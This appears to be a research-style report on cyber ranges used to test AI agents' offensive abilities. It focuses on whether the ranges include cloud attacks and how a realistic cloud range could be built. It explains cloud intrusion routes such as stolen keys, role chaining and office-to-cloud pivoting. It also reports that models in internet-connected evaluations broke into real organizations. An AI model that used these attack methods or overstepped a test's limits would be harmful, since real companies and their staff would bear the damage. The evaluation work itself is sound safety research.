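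An attacker who works on many things at once can also be harder to remove. The ransomware agents created several ways back in, using sign-in keys, functions, cloud identities and build pipelines. If the victim had revoked one stolen key, the attacker could have returned by another route. Unit 42 therefore advises companies to revoke credentials, stop pipelines and isolate cloud accounts at the same time.

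Speed also changes which victims are worth attacking. A skilled criminal who needs two weeks for each victim will probably choose large companies and ignore Brindle. If agents can do most of the work in a day, a firm of Brindle's size becomes a more reasonable target, and weaknesses that nobody had time to look for become dangerous. A Google researcher predicts in ITPro's *we can assume that all threat actors are using ai* that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

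Suppose Brindle's administrator reads the control plane log once a day and always recognizes an intruder. If an attack starts at a random time and lasts *T* hours, the chance that he reads the log during the attack is *T*/24, up to 100%.

| Length of the attack | Chance that a daily check falls during it |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 100%, with about 14 checks |
| 72 hours | 100%, with about 3 checks |
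| 10 hours | 42% |
| 8 minutes | 0.6% |

Checking the log every hour would catch the ten-hour attack early, but 87% of the time the eight-minute attack would be over before the next check. To stop an attack that fast, Brindle would need either software that automatically cuts off a suspicious identity, or to have narrowed the role and revoked the key before the intruder arrived.

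## Do the cyber ranges used to test AI include the cloud?

Two of the six published tests compared below include cloud tasks. The other four imitate company networks, and no cloud account appears in their published descriptions.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight imitation company networks and lists "cloud IAM abuse" among the things it doesn't test. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that builds such networks automatically. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) tests agents on GOAD, a public practice lab for attacks on Active Directory. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes The Last Ones, a range from the UK government's AI Security Institute, as a simulated corporate network.

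The two exceptions come from OpenAI and Wiz. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used five small ranges, two of which involve Azure. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* presents 257 challenges, with a category for cloud misconfigurations.

In the table, "none described" means the researchers list the range's contents but don't mention the item in question. "Not disclosed" means their description is too brief to tell.

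| Range | Hosts | Directory | Cloud identity | Cloud storage | Hybrid link | Defenders | How success is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCyberRange | 156 in 8 networks | No Windows domain attacks | Excluded | None described | None described | Antivirus, decoys, simulated defender | Marker files on machines |
| RangeFactory | About 7 to 50 per network | None described | None described | None described | None described | None described | Hidden objectives, in order |
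| GOAD | 5 | Active Directory, 3 domains | None described | None described | None described | None described | Techniques proven, domains taken over |
| The Last Ones | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Share of 32 steps |
| OpenAI's five ranges | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Azure credentials in one | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Completing the task |
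| Wiz's cloud challenges | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Misconfigurations, types not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Finding a hidden string |

These six don't represent every range in use, and AI companies keep some of theirs private. Irregular, a security company that worked with the institute on the original study of The Last Ones, has only partly described its private scenarios, so outsiders can't tell how many include a cloud account.

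### Networks made of software flaws

AgentCyberRange's networks have between 15 and 23 machines each. Each machine is a software container, an isolated package that behaves like a separate computer. Of the 156 machines in total, 43 are on the intended attack paths, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. An agent receives the addresses of one or more entry points, breaks in, and uses each machine it controls to reach the next part of the network. The attack paths involve 12 kinds of technique, such as finding passwords, reusing them and gaining higher permissions on a machine.

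Parts of these attacks resemble cloud intrusions. In one AgentCyberRange network, the agent can find a password in the company's wiki that opens its code repository, and later take over a build server. The agents in Unit 42's ransomware case also searched a company's code and took over a build pipeline, and obtained cloud access keys. In AgentCyberRange, the credentials lead only to other machines on the same network. None of the agents tested there completed a path like this without hints, because they didn't search the wiki systematically after taking it over.

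A separate set of tasks covers 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Twelve are server-side request forgery, the type of flaw Datadog describes in the Capital One breach. An agent passes one of these tasks by making the application send a request to a machine the researchers are monitoring. The task ends there, so the agent, unlike the Capital One intruder, never obtains or uses cloud credentials.

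On the network attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with an average of 31.7% over three attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%, not counting 12 runs in which it refused to attack. All the single-attempt scores that Liu and colleagues report for these networks are multiples of 1/41, so the researchers seem to have scored 41 targets, of which GPT-5.5 reached 13 in a typical attempt. They call this part of the benchmark "post-exploitation", which normally means the stage after a first break-in, but the agents had to break in themselves. When the researchers also told GPT-5.5 the network's layout and weaknesses, its average rose to 46.3%.

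Jiang and colleagues generated networks from known flaws instead of designing them by hand. Their software packaged 239 flaws in containers and recorded what access each one required and what access it gave an attacker. It then joined flaws into chains of three, so that each break-in made the next possible, and added ordinary machines around them. Finally, an AI agent tried each attack from start to finish to check that it worked. Of 1,840 candidate networks, 1,148 passed.

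The total of 1,148 counts each of 287 different attack chains four times, once for each network size, so the collection is less varied than it looks. All the chains are straight lines through three layers of a company network.

Jiang and colleagues describe their chains as centered on CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Brindle's public bucket has no entry, because the storage software works correctly. A method that starts from the catalogue will therefore rarely produce a cloud misconfiguration. The Exchange hybrid flaw has an entry, but an attack on it needs Microsoft's cloud, and Jiang and colleagues accepted only services they could run themselves.

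They tested four models and counted how often each completed the whole chain:

| What the agent knew | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry address and objective | 15.4% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Also the network's layout | 20.1% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 6.6% |
| Also the flaw in each target and any credentials needed | 55.7% | 41.2% | 36.2% | 23.5% |

Giving the models a map of the network helped only a little, but naming the flaws made every model at least two and a half times as successful. Finding the right flaw was evidently a large part of the difficulty. Some of the improvement may also come from the models having read about these public flaws in training.

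Adding irrelevant machines had a smaller effect. Success fell by around 10 percentage points for every model between the smallest networks, with about 7 visible machines, and the largest, with about 50. The agents also used 51–74% more tool calls in the large networks.

### Misconfigurations in an office directory

By contrast, most of the weaknesses in GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, are bad settings. The security company Orange Cyberdefense maintains the lab, which has five Windows servers in three domains. A domain is a group of users and computers managed by its own domain controllers. The domains are grouped into two forests that trust each other.

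The planted weaknesses include reused passwords, accounts with too much control over other accounts, and services that can act on behalf of other users. Some closely resemble cloud weaknesses. For example, an Active Directory account that can rewrite the permissions on a more powerful account lets an intruder gain more access, much as an AWS role that can edit its own policy does.

The GOAD range has plenty of misconfigurations, but an intruder can exploit them only from inside the office network. Dos Santos describes no cloud directory and no Entra Connect server in the lab, so an agent can't practise moving from the office network into the cloud, as Storm-0501 did.

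dos Santos tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Each worked through NeuroSploit, a program that gives a model instructions for particular attacks, keeps track of what it has found and asks a different model to check its claims. The agents began with an ordinary employee's password. With NeuroSploit, they covered 96–100% of the attack techniques in the test, and Opus 4.8 took over all three domains in 134 minutes. Models working without NeuroSploit covered only 21–54%, though dos Santos ran that comparison with just three versions of Claude Opus.

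NeuroSploit includes 22 sets of instructions for attacking Active Directory and seven plans for longer attacks, which together cover many of GOAD's known weaknesses. The high scores therefore partly measure how well the instructions fit the lab. The models' training data may also have included solutions to GOAD, because the lab is public. The study has one author, dos Santos, who ran each test three times, so the figures would be more convincing if someone else repeated the tests.

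### The Last Ones

In The Last Ones, an agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and requires the agent to steal credentials, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. McFadyen and colleagues score an agent by the share of steps it completes.

The study used existing results for five models released between September 2025 and April 2026. Each model had five attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges from start to finish.

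McFadyen and colleagues describe The Last Ones without giving the number of machines, specifying whether the network uses Active Directory, or mentioning a cloud account. The task sounds like an attack on an office network, but the description is short, so the range could still include a cloud component.

### What counts as a success

Liu and colleagues count a machine as taken over when the agent has written a marker file to it. If the task requires administrator permissions, the file must be in a folder only an administrator can change. A program can check for these files, which makes the scoring quick and hard to dispute.

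This method measures how many machines the agent controls. According to the agents' instructions, reaching more machines usually scores better than gaining full control of one. Brindle's AWS intruder would earn at most one marker for stealing the salary files, and none if the intruder started from the contractor's old access key.

Another rule shows more clearly that AgentCyberRange has no control plane for agents to attack. Markers don't count if an agent places them by using the software that runs the containers. The rule makes sense, because that software is part of the test equipment and doesn't belong to the imaginary company. But the software also creates and deletes the machines, so it is the range's nearest equivalent to a control plane. Taking it over would count as cheating, even though taking over the control plane of a real cloud account would be a serious attack on the company.

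RangeFactory also scores progress by hiding one objective on each vulnerable machine. The Last Ones ends with data theft, as Unit 42's staged Zealot attack did. Data theft is a better goal for cloud ranges because an agent can achieve it without taking over many machines.

### Why researchers build office networks

Office networks take little computing power or time to copy and reset. Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on one server with 32 processor cores. Jiang and colleagues needed an average of 16 minutes to set up a network and make a first attempt at the attack. dos Santos restored GOAD from a saved copy before each run, so every model started from the same conditions.

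Researchers can't copy a cloud account in the same way, because AWS, Microsoft and Google run the control planes themselves. They can rent a real account and plant weaknesses in it, as Unit 42 did on Google Cloud. They then have to pay for what the agents use and make sure that the agents can't reach anyone else's resources. The provider may also change its service between tests. Researchers can instead imitate the control plane. An imitation is easier to isolate and makes tests easier to repeat, but it may respond differently from the real one.

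An office range also represents something most large companies have. Dos Santos cites an estimate that over 90% of the 1,000 largest US companies manage identities with Active Directory. But habit may also partly explain the choice of an office range. Liu and colleagues compare seven benchmarks by whether they cover web attacks, attacks inside a network, realistic software and previously unknown flaws, but not by whether they include the cloud.

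### Azure in OpenAI's ranges

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, could become in the hands of a skilled attacker. They trained a version of it on 264 hacking puzzles, then tested it and other models on five ranges:

| Range | Difficulty | What the agent had to do | Cloud element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SSRF | Easy | Get Azure credentials through a web server's flaw and use them to open a route to another machine | Azure credentials and a network rule |
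| Basic C2 | Easy | Set up remote control of an isolated virtual machine | Azure network rules as an obstacle |
| Simple Privilege Escalation | Easy | Find a misconfiguration and use it to gain permissions in a small network | None described |
| Taint Shared Content | Easy | Combine a database attack, tampering with shared files and privilege escalation | None described |
| Online Retailer | Medium | Move between a shopping website's machines using several flaws and leaked credentials | None described |

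Azure SSRF contains the main elements of a cloud intrusion. A web flaw exposes credentials, and the agent uses them to change a setting that controls access to the target. Wallace and colleagues write that the agent's main challenges are finding the flaw and then realizing that it should use the credentials. An agent that only scanned for more machines would not find the solution.

The range therefore shows that AI companies test agents on more than office networks, but it is a narrow example. Wallace and colleagues rate it as easy and say it needs little planning. They don't explain which identity the credentials belong to or why that identity could change the network rule, so we can't tell whether the weakness was an over-privileged managed identity or something else. They also describe no role chaining, public storage or link to an office directory.

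The cloud seems to play a smaller part in Basic C2. Azure's rules restrict which network connections the agent can make, much as an office firewall would. Wallace and colleagues don't mention any Azure credentials or permissions that the agent could use to change those rules.

Without hints, every model, including OpenAI's o3, the strongest in the comparison, scored 0% on all five ranges. The models also failed the three ranges whose descriptions mention no cloud element, so the result doesn't show that cloud attacks were harder. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general problems with working as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early.

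The researchers had no human results for comparison, though they expected a security professional to solve all five. The scores of zero are now mainly of historical interest because Zealot has completed a similar attack on Google Cloud with some human help.

### Wiz's cloud challenges

Wiz introduced its benchmark in February 2026, with 257 challenges covering unknown software flaws, known flaws in code, programming interfaces, websites and the cloud. In the cloud challenges, agents have to exploit misconfigurations in several steps on AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes. Wiz bases the challenges on weaknesses its researchers encounter. Of the six tests, this one has the widest cloud coverage and is the only one that includes all three major providers.

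An agent solves a cloud challenge by finding a flag, a string of text that it should be able to read only if the attack succeeds. Flags suit cloud tasks well because a tester can put one in a private bucket or a database and doesn't need to count machines.

In the introduction, Wiz doesn't state how many of the 257 challenges are in the cloud category or which misconfigurations they contain, so readers can't judge how realistic the category is. A set of mostly public buckets would test something very different from a set of mostly over-privileged roles.

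Wiz also gives no scores in the introduction. It reports only that results vary greatly between categories, that the same model can do much better or worse with a different agent program, and that no combination of model and program leads in every category. Wiz sells cloud security, so it benefits from interest in cloud attacks, but it has no obvious reason to favor one model over another.

It is also unclear whether the agents reach real cloud accounts. Wiz runs each challenge in a container with an isolated network and supplies the cloud providers' usual command-line tools, which normally send requests over the internet to the provider's control plane. Wiz may let those requests through, or it may run an imitation control plane to answer them.

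The difference could affect the results. An imitation that ignored denials would let an agent do things AWS would refuse, and one that supported only a few operations would have fewer escalation paths than a real account. Real accounts would avoid both problems, but the tester would have to set up realistic permissions in them.

Wiz gives each agent three attempts at a challenge and counts the best one. This raises scores compared with an average. If an agent had an independent 31.7% chance of success on every task, its best-of-three score would be

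1 − (1 − 0.317)³ ≈ 68%

GPT-5.5 averaged 31.7% in AgentCyberRange, and its best-of-three score was 43.9%. Extra attempts helped less than the formula predicts because the model tended to succeed and fail on the same targets each time. They still added 12 percentage points, enough that comparing a best-of-three score with an average is misleading.

### How current are the results?

The best results from the six tests come from different models, starting points and limits:

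| Test | Best result | Starting point | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCyberRange | 31.7% of targets on average (GPT-5.5) | Entry addresses | 500 steps, 2 hours |
| RangeFactory | 15.4% of chains completed (Kimi-K3) | Entry address and objective | 300 turns, 1 hour |
| GOAD | All three domains in 134 minutes (Opus 4.8 with NeuroSploit) | Employee's password | 8 hours |
| The Last Ones | Completed from start to finish (Mythos Preview) | Not disclosed | Up to 100 million tokens |
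| OpenAI's five ranges | 0% (all models) | No hints | Not disclosed |
| Wiz's cloud challenges | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No time limit per challenge |

These figures don't show which ranges are harder or which models are more skilled. McFadyen and colleagues found that models did substantially better on cybersecurity tasks when they could process more text, and that newer models often gained more from the extra text. Higher text limits might therefore raise the scores on AgentCyberRange and RangeFactory.

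The four tests whose descriptions mention no cloud component all have results for models released in 2026, and dos Santos's results include GPT-6 Astra. The two tests with cloud tasks are less informative about current models because Wallace and colleagues tested models from 2025, and Wiz's introduction doesn't name the models Wiz tested or give their scores.

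## Does leaving out the cloud make range results misleading?

In AgentCyberRange, RangeFactory and GOAD, an agent succeeds by taking over machines. Scores from such ranges could overstate or understate the danger to a real company, depending on whether an intruder has to go through the cloud and how well agents attack cloud accounts.

### One host score, many possible dangers

In this invented example, an agent succeeds against 32% of companies when it can do everything on office machines. At half of all companies, the valuable data is in a cloud account that the agent must attack instead. If *w* is the share of companies that need a cloud attack, *h* is the success rate on office networks and *c* is the success rate in the cloud, then

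overall success = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *c*

The agent's overall success rate is 21% if it succeeds in 10% of cloud attacks, and 56% if it succeeds in 80% of them. In both cases, its success rate on a host range is 32%.

If we know nothing about *c*, the overall rate could be anywhere from 16% to 66%. The width of that interval always equals *w*, so if attackers needed to attack the cloud at only a tenth of companies, the interval would shrink to between 29% and 39%. Nobody seems to have measured *w*. The counts from Google, Mandiant and Unit 42 show how intruders first got in, but not where they had to go afterward.

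Many companies also have both an office network and a cloud account. An extortionist could harm Brindle through either one, while Storm-0501 took over office networks first and then crossed into the cloud. The same invented success rates give very different results in these cases:

| Where the intruder has to succeed | Calculation | If *c* is 10% | If *c* is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office at half the companies, cloud at the others | ½ × 0.32 + ½ × *c* | 21% | 56% |
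| Either one, at every company | 1 − (1 − 0.32) × (1 − *c*) | 39% | 86% |
| Office first and then cloud, at every company | 0.32 × *c* | 3% | 26% |

A host score can only be too low when either route is enough, because the cloud gives the intruder another chance, and can only be too high when the intruder needs both. The last two rows assume that success on one side doesn't affect the chance of success on the other, but an alarm in the office might lead the company to lock its cloud accounts.

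### Why host scores might be too low

Unit 42 argues that the cloud's documented, programmable interfaces suit agents. If so, agents may do better in the cloud than on the office networks where researchers usually test them. Real cloud accounts also have many weaknesses, and an intruder may need to control only one machine or none.

An attack that involves fewer machines could have fewer chances to fail. Jiang and colleagues found that 24.5–47.0% of the runs that exploited the first flaw in a RangeFactory network still failed to finish the attack, which required exploiting two more flaws. If those two were equally hard, the agents failed at each one about 13–27% of the time, so an attack with one flaw left would fail about half as often.

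But a cloud attack can have many steps even if it involves few machines. The two real AWS accounts that Hu and Khurshid tested each contained an escalation path of at least five steps. An agent can fail at any step, for example by overlooking a role or misreading a policy.

The strongest evidence that agents can handle such paths comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built The Last Ones. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the institute's AWS research platform. The copy matched the live platform's settings and defenses but held no real data. Several models found and exploited weaknesses that nobody had planted and the staff hadn't known about.

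The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine and tried to reach data that a researcher shouldn't see. One model found a five-step path to other users' work and data for under £150 in model costs. The path depended on a mistake in how the platform separated its users. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

This is better evidence than Unit 42's Zealot test because the weaknesses were real. But AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed or compare the result with an attack on an office network. A security researcher also steered a model through part of the exercise and approved each action. AISI credits both this method and the autonomous agent with finding the isolation mistake.

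When the models reviewed the platform's source code, they also rated many issues as high or critical that engineers later found to be minor, impossible to exploit or already fixed elsewhere. An intruder who trusted those ratings would waste time on attacks that fail, though each failed attempt might take very little effort.

### Why host scores might be too high

Cloud defenses could stop an agent that does well on an office range. The control plane can record requests in one place, so a company doesn't have to collect evidence from every machine. But in AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities. Central logging therefore makes cloud attacks harder mainly at companies that also have good detection software and someone to respond.

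Organization-wide limits could block an agent even when its identity has dangerous permissions. But Datadog found that very few companies use them to restrict where credentials work, so a range that applied them to every account would be unrealistically well protected.

Short-lived credentials could hinder a slow agent. Claude Opus 4.8 took 134 minutes to take over GOAD's three domains. In an AWS attack of that length, an agent using a chained role session, which lasts at most an hour, would have to renew it at least twice. It could do so if it still controlled the original identity, so expiry would mainly stop agents that had lost access to that identity or didn't work out why their requests had begun to fail.

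Planted weaknesses, like those in the Zealot test, are a more serious source of error because a real intruder may start on a machine that gives no useful access. In Datadog's 2024 data, only 2.8% of AWS virtual machines had permissions that lead to administrator access. A range that always starts the agent on such a machine makes this weakness about 36 times as common as in that data.

This is a reason to doubt scores from both kinds of range, because builders plant paths in office networks too. Adding a cloud account with an easy planted path could make a range less realistic than it would be without the cloud.

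### Do office skills carry over?

Leaving out the cloud would matter little if agents needed the same skills in an AWS account as in an office network. In both, they have to search for credentials, work out what each one gives access to and remember what they have tried. AISI considers the skills behind its five-step attack similar to those its ranges test. It has some incentive to reach that conclusion because it built the ranges, but its staff also know both the attack and the ranges well.

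Many cloud intrusions start on a hacked machine, so skill at attacking hosts is also useful for getting into the cloud. The incident figures from Google Cloud and Mandiant don't show what share start this way, partly because some stolen identities may have come from hacked laptops.

No published test discussed here runs the same models on matched office and cloud attacks. The closest comparison is Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, the results page for its benchmark, which compares 20 cloud challenges with challenges on code, programming interfaces (APIs) and websites. It lists 35 combinations of a model and an agent program, the software that lets the model use tools and act repeatedly. Some of its results are:

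| Model | Agent program | Code flaws (176 tasks) | APIs (19) | Websites (31) | Cloud (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 39% | 90% | 52% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 44% | 74% | 52% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 49% | 84% | 42% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | 29% | 74% | 39% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Code | 35% | 84% | 36% | 30% |
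| Gemini 3 Pro | OpenCode | 12% | 38% | 7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 37% | 55% | 19% | 10% |

In 27 of the 35 combinations, the cloud score is lower than the website score. This doesn't show that cloud accounts are harder to attack, because Wiz chose how difficult to make each challenge. There are also few challenges. The best cloud score, 40%, is eight out of 20. If those 20 were a random sample of similar challenges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

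Wiz's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*, a summary of the company's technical report, describes cloud exploitation as "still out of reach". That is too strong, because one combination in the benchmark solves two challenges in five, though Wiz counts the best of three attempts.

Combinations that do well on websites also tend to do well in the cloud. Across all 35, the correlation between website and cloud scores is 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between code and cloud scores is 0.57. These figures may overstate how closely the skills are related, because many of the combinations share a model or agent program. They give some support to the idea that one kind of test can help rank models for another.

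Even a good ranking doesn't show how dangerous the agents are. If every agent did half as well in the cloud as on office networks, a host range would rank them correctly but overstate their cloud success rates. Success also depends on the agent program. Gemini 3 Pro solved 40% of the cloud challenges with Gemini CLI but only 15% with OpenCode, a bigger difference than the gap between many models.

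Comparing scores across separate studies doesn't show how the cloud itself affects results, because the tests also differ in difficulty, instructions and scoring. Opus 4.8 took over all of GOAD with dos Santos's specialized program but solved only 30% of Wiz's cloud challenges, which makes the cloud look harder. Opus 4.7 also solved 30% of Wiz's challenges but averaged only 15.0% on the office networks that Liu and colleagues built, which suggests the opposite.

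A proper comparison needs office and cloud tasks of similar difficulty. Researchers could time human professionals on the tasks and pair each office task with a cloud task that takes about as long. Comparing the same agents' scores within each pair would give a fairer estimate of whether host ranges overstate or understate the agents' ability.

### What a representative cloud range needs

A range builder could use measured rates to decide which weaknesses to include. Suppose an account has 20 virtual machines, each independently given dangerous roles at the rates Datadog found in 2024. About 98% of accounts built this way would have at least one machine with broad access to data that an intruder could steal, and about 43% would have at least one machine that leads to full administrator control.

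Building many accounts with no escalation path would be expensive and teach the researchers little about the agents' skill. They could instead build mostly accounts with a path and correct the score afterward. If an agent succeeded in 60% of the accounts with a path, and 43% of real accounts had one, its estimated success rate across real accounts would be 0.60 × 0.43, or 26%. A few accounts without a path would still help the researchers check whether the agent falsely claims success or does damage while searching.

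The builder would have to guess how weaknesses occur together. Datadog publishes separate rates for public buckets, old keys and dangerous roles, but an attack may need several of them in one account. The eight-minute AWS takeover depended on four weaknesses. Real mistakes also cluster, so choosing each one independently could produce accounts that hardly resemble real ones.

The range also needs many harmless identities. The real accounts that Hu and Khurshid tested averaged 204 users, roles and other entities. An agent can try every role in an account that has only five, but in a large account it has to decide which are worth investigating. The builder could make some identities decoys that look powerful but set off an alarm when anyone uses them. Liu and colleagues put decoy machines in some of their office networks, and the agents they tested triggered them.

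The researchers should turn monitoring on and record whether an alarm came before the agent reached its goal. They could score the same attack against basic and advanced detection, since the two performed so differently at AISI. They would also have to decide what happens after an alarm. If nobody responds, the test measures whether the agent can succeed in an account whose owner ignores warnings, which may be realistic for some small companies.

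If a range linked its office network to its cloud account, agents could attempt what Storm-0501 did. Without that link, the range can only test attacks on each one separately.

The score should depend on the permissions an agent gains or the data it reaches. Hidden strings like Wiz's can measure data theft. For privilege escalation, a program could check whether the agent's identity can now perform an action that AWS denied at the start.

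*SIR-Bench* (2026) already does much of this, though its purpose is to test AI agents that investigate security incidents. It creates AWS accounts with machines, buckets and roles, then replays attacks based on real incidents, including role chaining and theft from buckets. A language model helped expand the 129 original cases into 794.

A range for attackers could borrow this method but let the agent choose the steps instead of replaying them. Because the cases come from incidents, they would show which weaknesses defenders have had to investigate but not how common each one is in ordinary accounts, so researchers would still need posture data to weight the results.

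### Real accounts or emulators?

A range builder can rent real cloud accounts and discard them afterward, or use an emulator, which imitates a provider's services on the builder's own computer. AWS (2026) uses real accounts in aws-bench, a set of tests for agents that do ordinary cloud work, released in July as a research preview. It comes with a tool that sets up and resets the test accounts. None of the task types in the announcement involves attacking an account, but a range for attackers could work in much the same way.

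Testing in a real account is realistic because the provider's own software decides whether to allow each request, but it also creates practical problems. According to InfoQ's *AWS Releases Aws-Bench to Evaluate Agents on Cloud Tasks* (2026), aws-bench needs access to an organization's management account and creates resources that can cost money even when idle. Because a management account controls so much, anyone who adapts aws-bench for attacks should probably create a separate organization that isn't used for real business.

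Agents can also spend money themselves. The intruder in the eight-minute takeover rented a machine for $32.77 an hour. If an agent did the same and nobody noticed for a week, the bill would be about $5,500.

Whatever one run leaves behind can distort the next run's results. AWS warns that these leftovers can make an aws-bench agent pass when it shouldn't or fail at random. In an attack test, an access key that one agent created could let the next agent skip the hardest step. InfoQ also reports that a language model grades most aws-bench tasks. A check of the account's actual state would be harder for an agent to fool.

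*IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) tests how well models write files that set up cloud systems. It avoided some of these problems by moving its benchmark from real AWS to LocalStack, an AWS emulator. The move removed the need to manage accounts, kept runs from affecting one another, and avoided AWS's limits on how fast a customer can send requests.

Removing those limits makes a test of attackers less realistic, because an agent could guess thousands of names or permissions without AWS slowing it down. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) reports that moto, another emulator, also imitates AWS's interfaces but not their delays or request limits.

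Permissions are an even bigger concern. By default, LocalStack lets anyone use every service without signing in, according to its *IAM Policy Enforcement*. A researcher who forgot to turn on permission checks would be testing agents in an account with no access control. With the checks on, LocalStack evaluates identity and resource policies, permission boundaries and organization-wide limits.

LocalStack's *IAM Coverage* lists only 52 operations whose permission checks the company has tested, out of more than 14,000 in AWS. The list doesn't include attaching a policy, creating an access key or assuming a role, which are central to privilege escalation. LocalStack supports all operations in principle, so these may work correctly, but a range builder would need to test them.

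Some of the gaps would remove whole kinds of attack or defense from a range. According to the coverage list, LocalStack doesn't correctly check permissions when someone changes a system through a template, one of the indirect routes that Hu and Khurshid describe. It doesn't support trust policies for people who sign in through an outside directory, so a range builder couldn't reproduce that kind of hybrid link. It also doesn't support the conditions that companies use to restrict credentials to their own network. The list may be out of date, since it omits the organization-wide limits that LocalStack now checks.

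| | Disposable real accounts | Emulators |
|---|---|---|
| Permission decisions | The provider's own | Approximate, with some features missing |
| Cost | Provider's charges, plus whatever the agent rents | Mostly the builder's own computers |
| Provider's testing rules | Apply to everything the agent does | Don't matter if the emulator is sealed off |
| Repeating a test | Needs careful cleaning, and services may change | Easy to restart from the same state |

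The providers do allow attacks on a customer's own account. AWS doesn't require approval for penetration tests there, but customers may not test AWS's underlying services or infrastructure outside their account. Microsoft stopped requiring approval for Azure tests in 2017, but it forbids testers to touch other customers' storage or use credentials they don't own, even ones that have leaked publicly.

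An agent could easily break these rules while pursuing its assigned goal. It might guess a bucket name that belongs to a stranger, or try a key it found in public code. Blocking most of the internet wouldn't fully prevent this, because many customers share the same control plane addresses, and a connection to the test account may also reach someone else's. The builder therefore has to restrict which accounts the agent can use as well as which addresses it can reach. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in internet-connected cyber evaluations had broken into real organizations.

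Wiz's containers had no internet access, which suggests that its cloud challenges used an emulator or some other local imitation of cloud services, though Wiz doesn't explain the setup.

Researchers may do best to use an emulator for large numbers of cheap runs, then repeat a sample of the same tasks in real accounts. They could trust the emulator more for those tasks if the scores agreed. Any differences would show which parts of the emulator needed work.

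### Could researchers use existing training labs?

Security staff already practise on deliberately vulnerable cloud environments. Semperis built one, EntraGoat, because it thought defenders had nowhere safe to practise against attacks on Entra ID. Semperis' *EntraGoat* installs weaknesses in a user's own Entra ID directory, where the user looks for a way to gain more permissions and find a flag. Each scenario has one script that creates the weakness and another that removes it, according to Help Net Security's *EntraGoat*.

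This gives researchers a real cloud directory, a clear goal and a way to start again, with little effort. But the exercises are made for students, so each one contains a path to the goal, and the selection doesn't show how common each weakness is. The scripts are also public, so a model's training data may include the exact settings they change. CloudGoat, a public practice lab for AWS, has the same drawback.

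Researchers could make these labs harder to recognize by changing the names, adding hundreds of ordinary accounts and installing several weaknesses at once. They could also remove one link from some attack paths, so that an agent repeating a memorized solution would fail.

A researcher could combine GOAD and EntraGoat into a hybrid range by connecting GOAD's office directory to a test Entra ID directory through an Entra Connect server. The researcher could then recreate the kind of synchronized administrator account that Storm-0501 used to move into the cloud in 2025.
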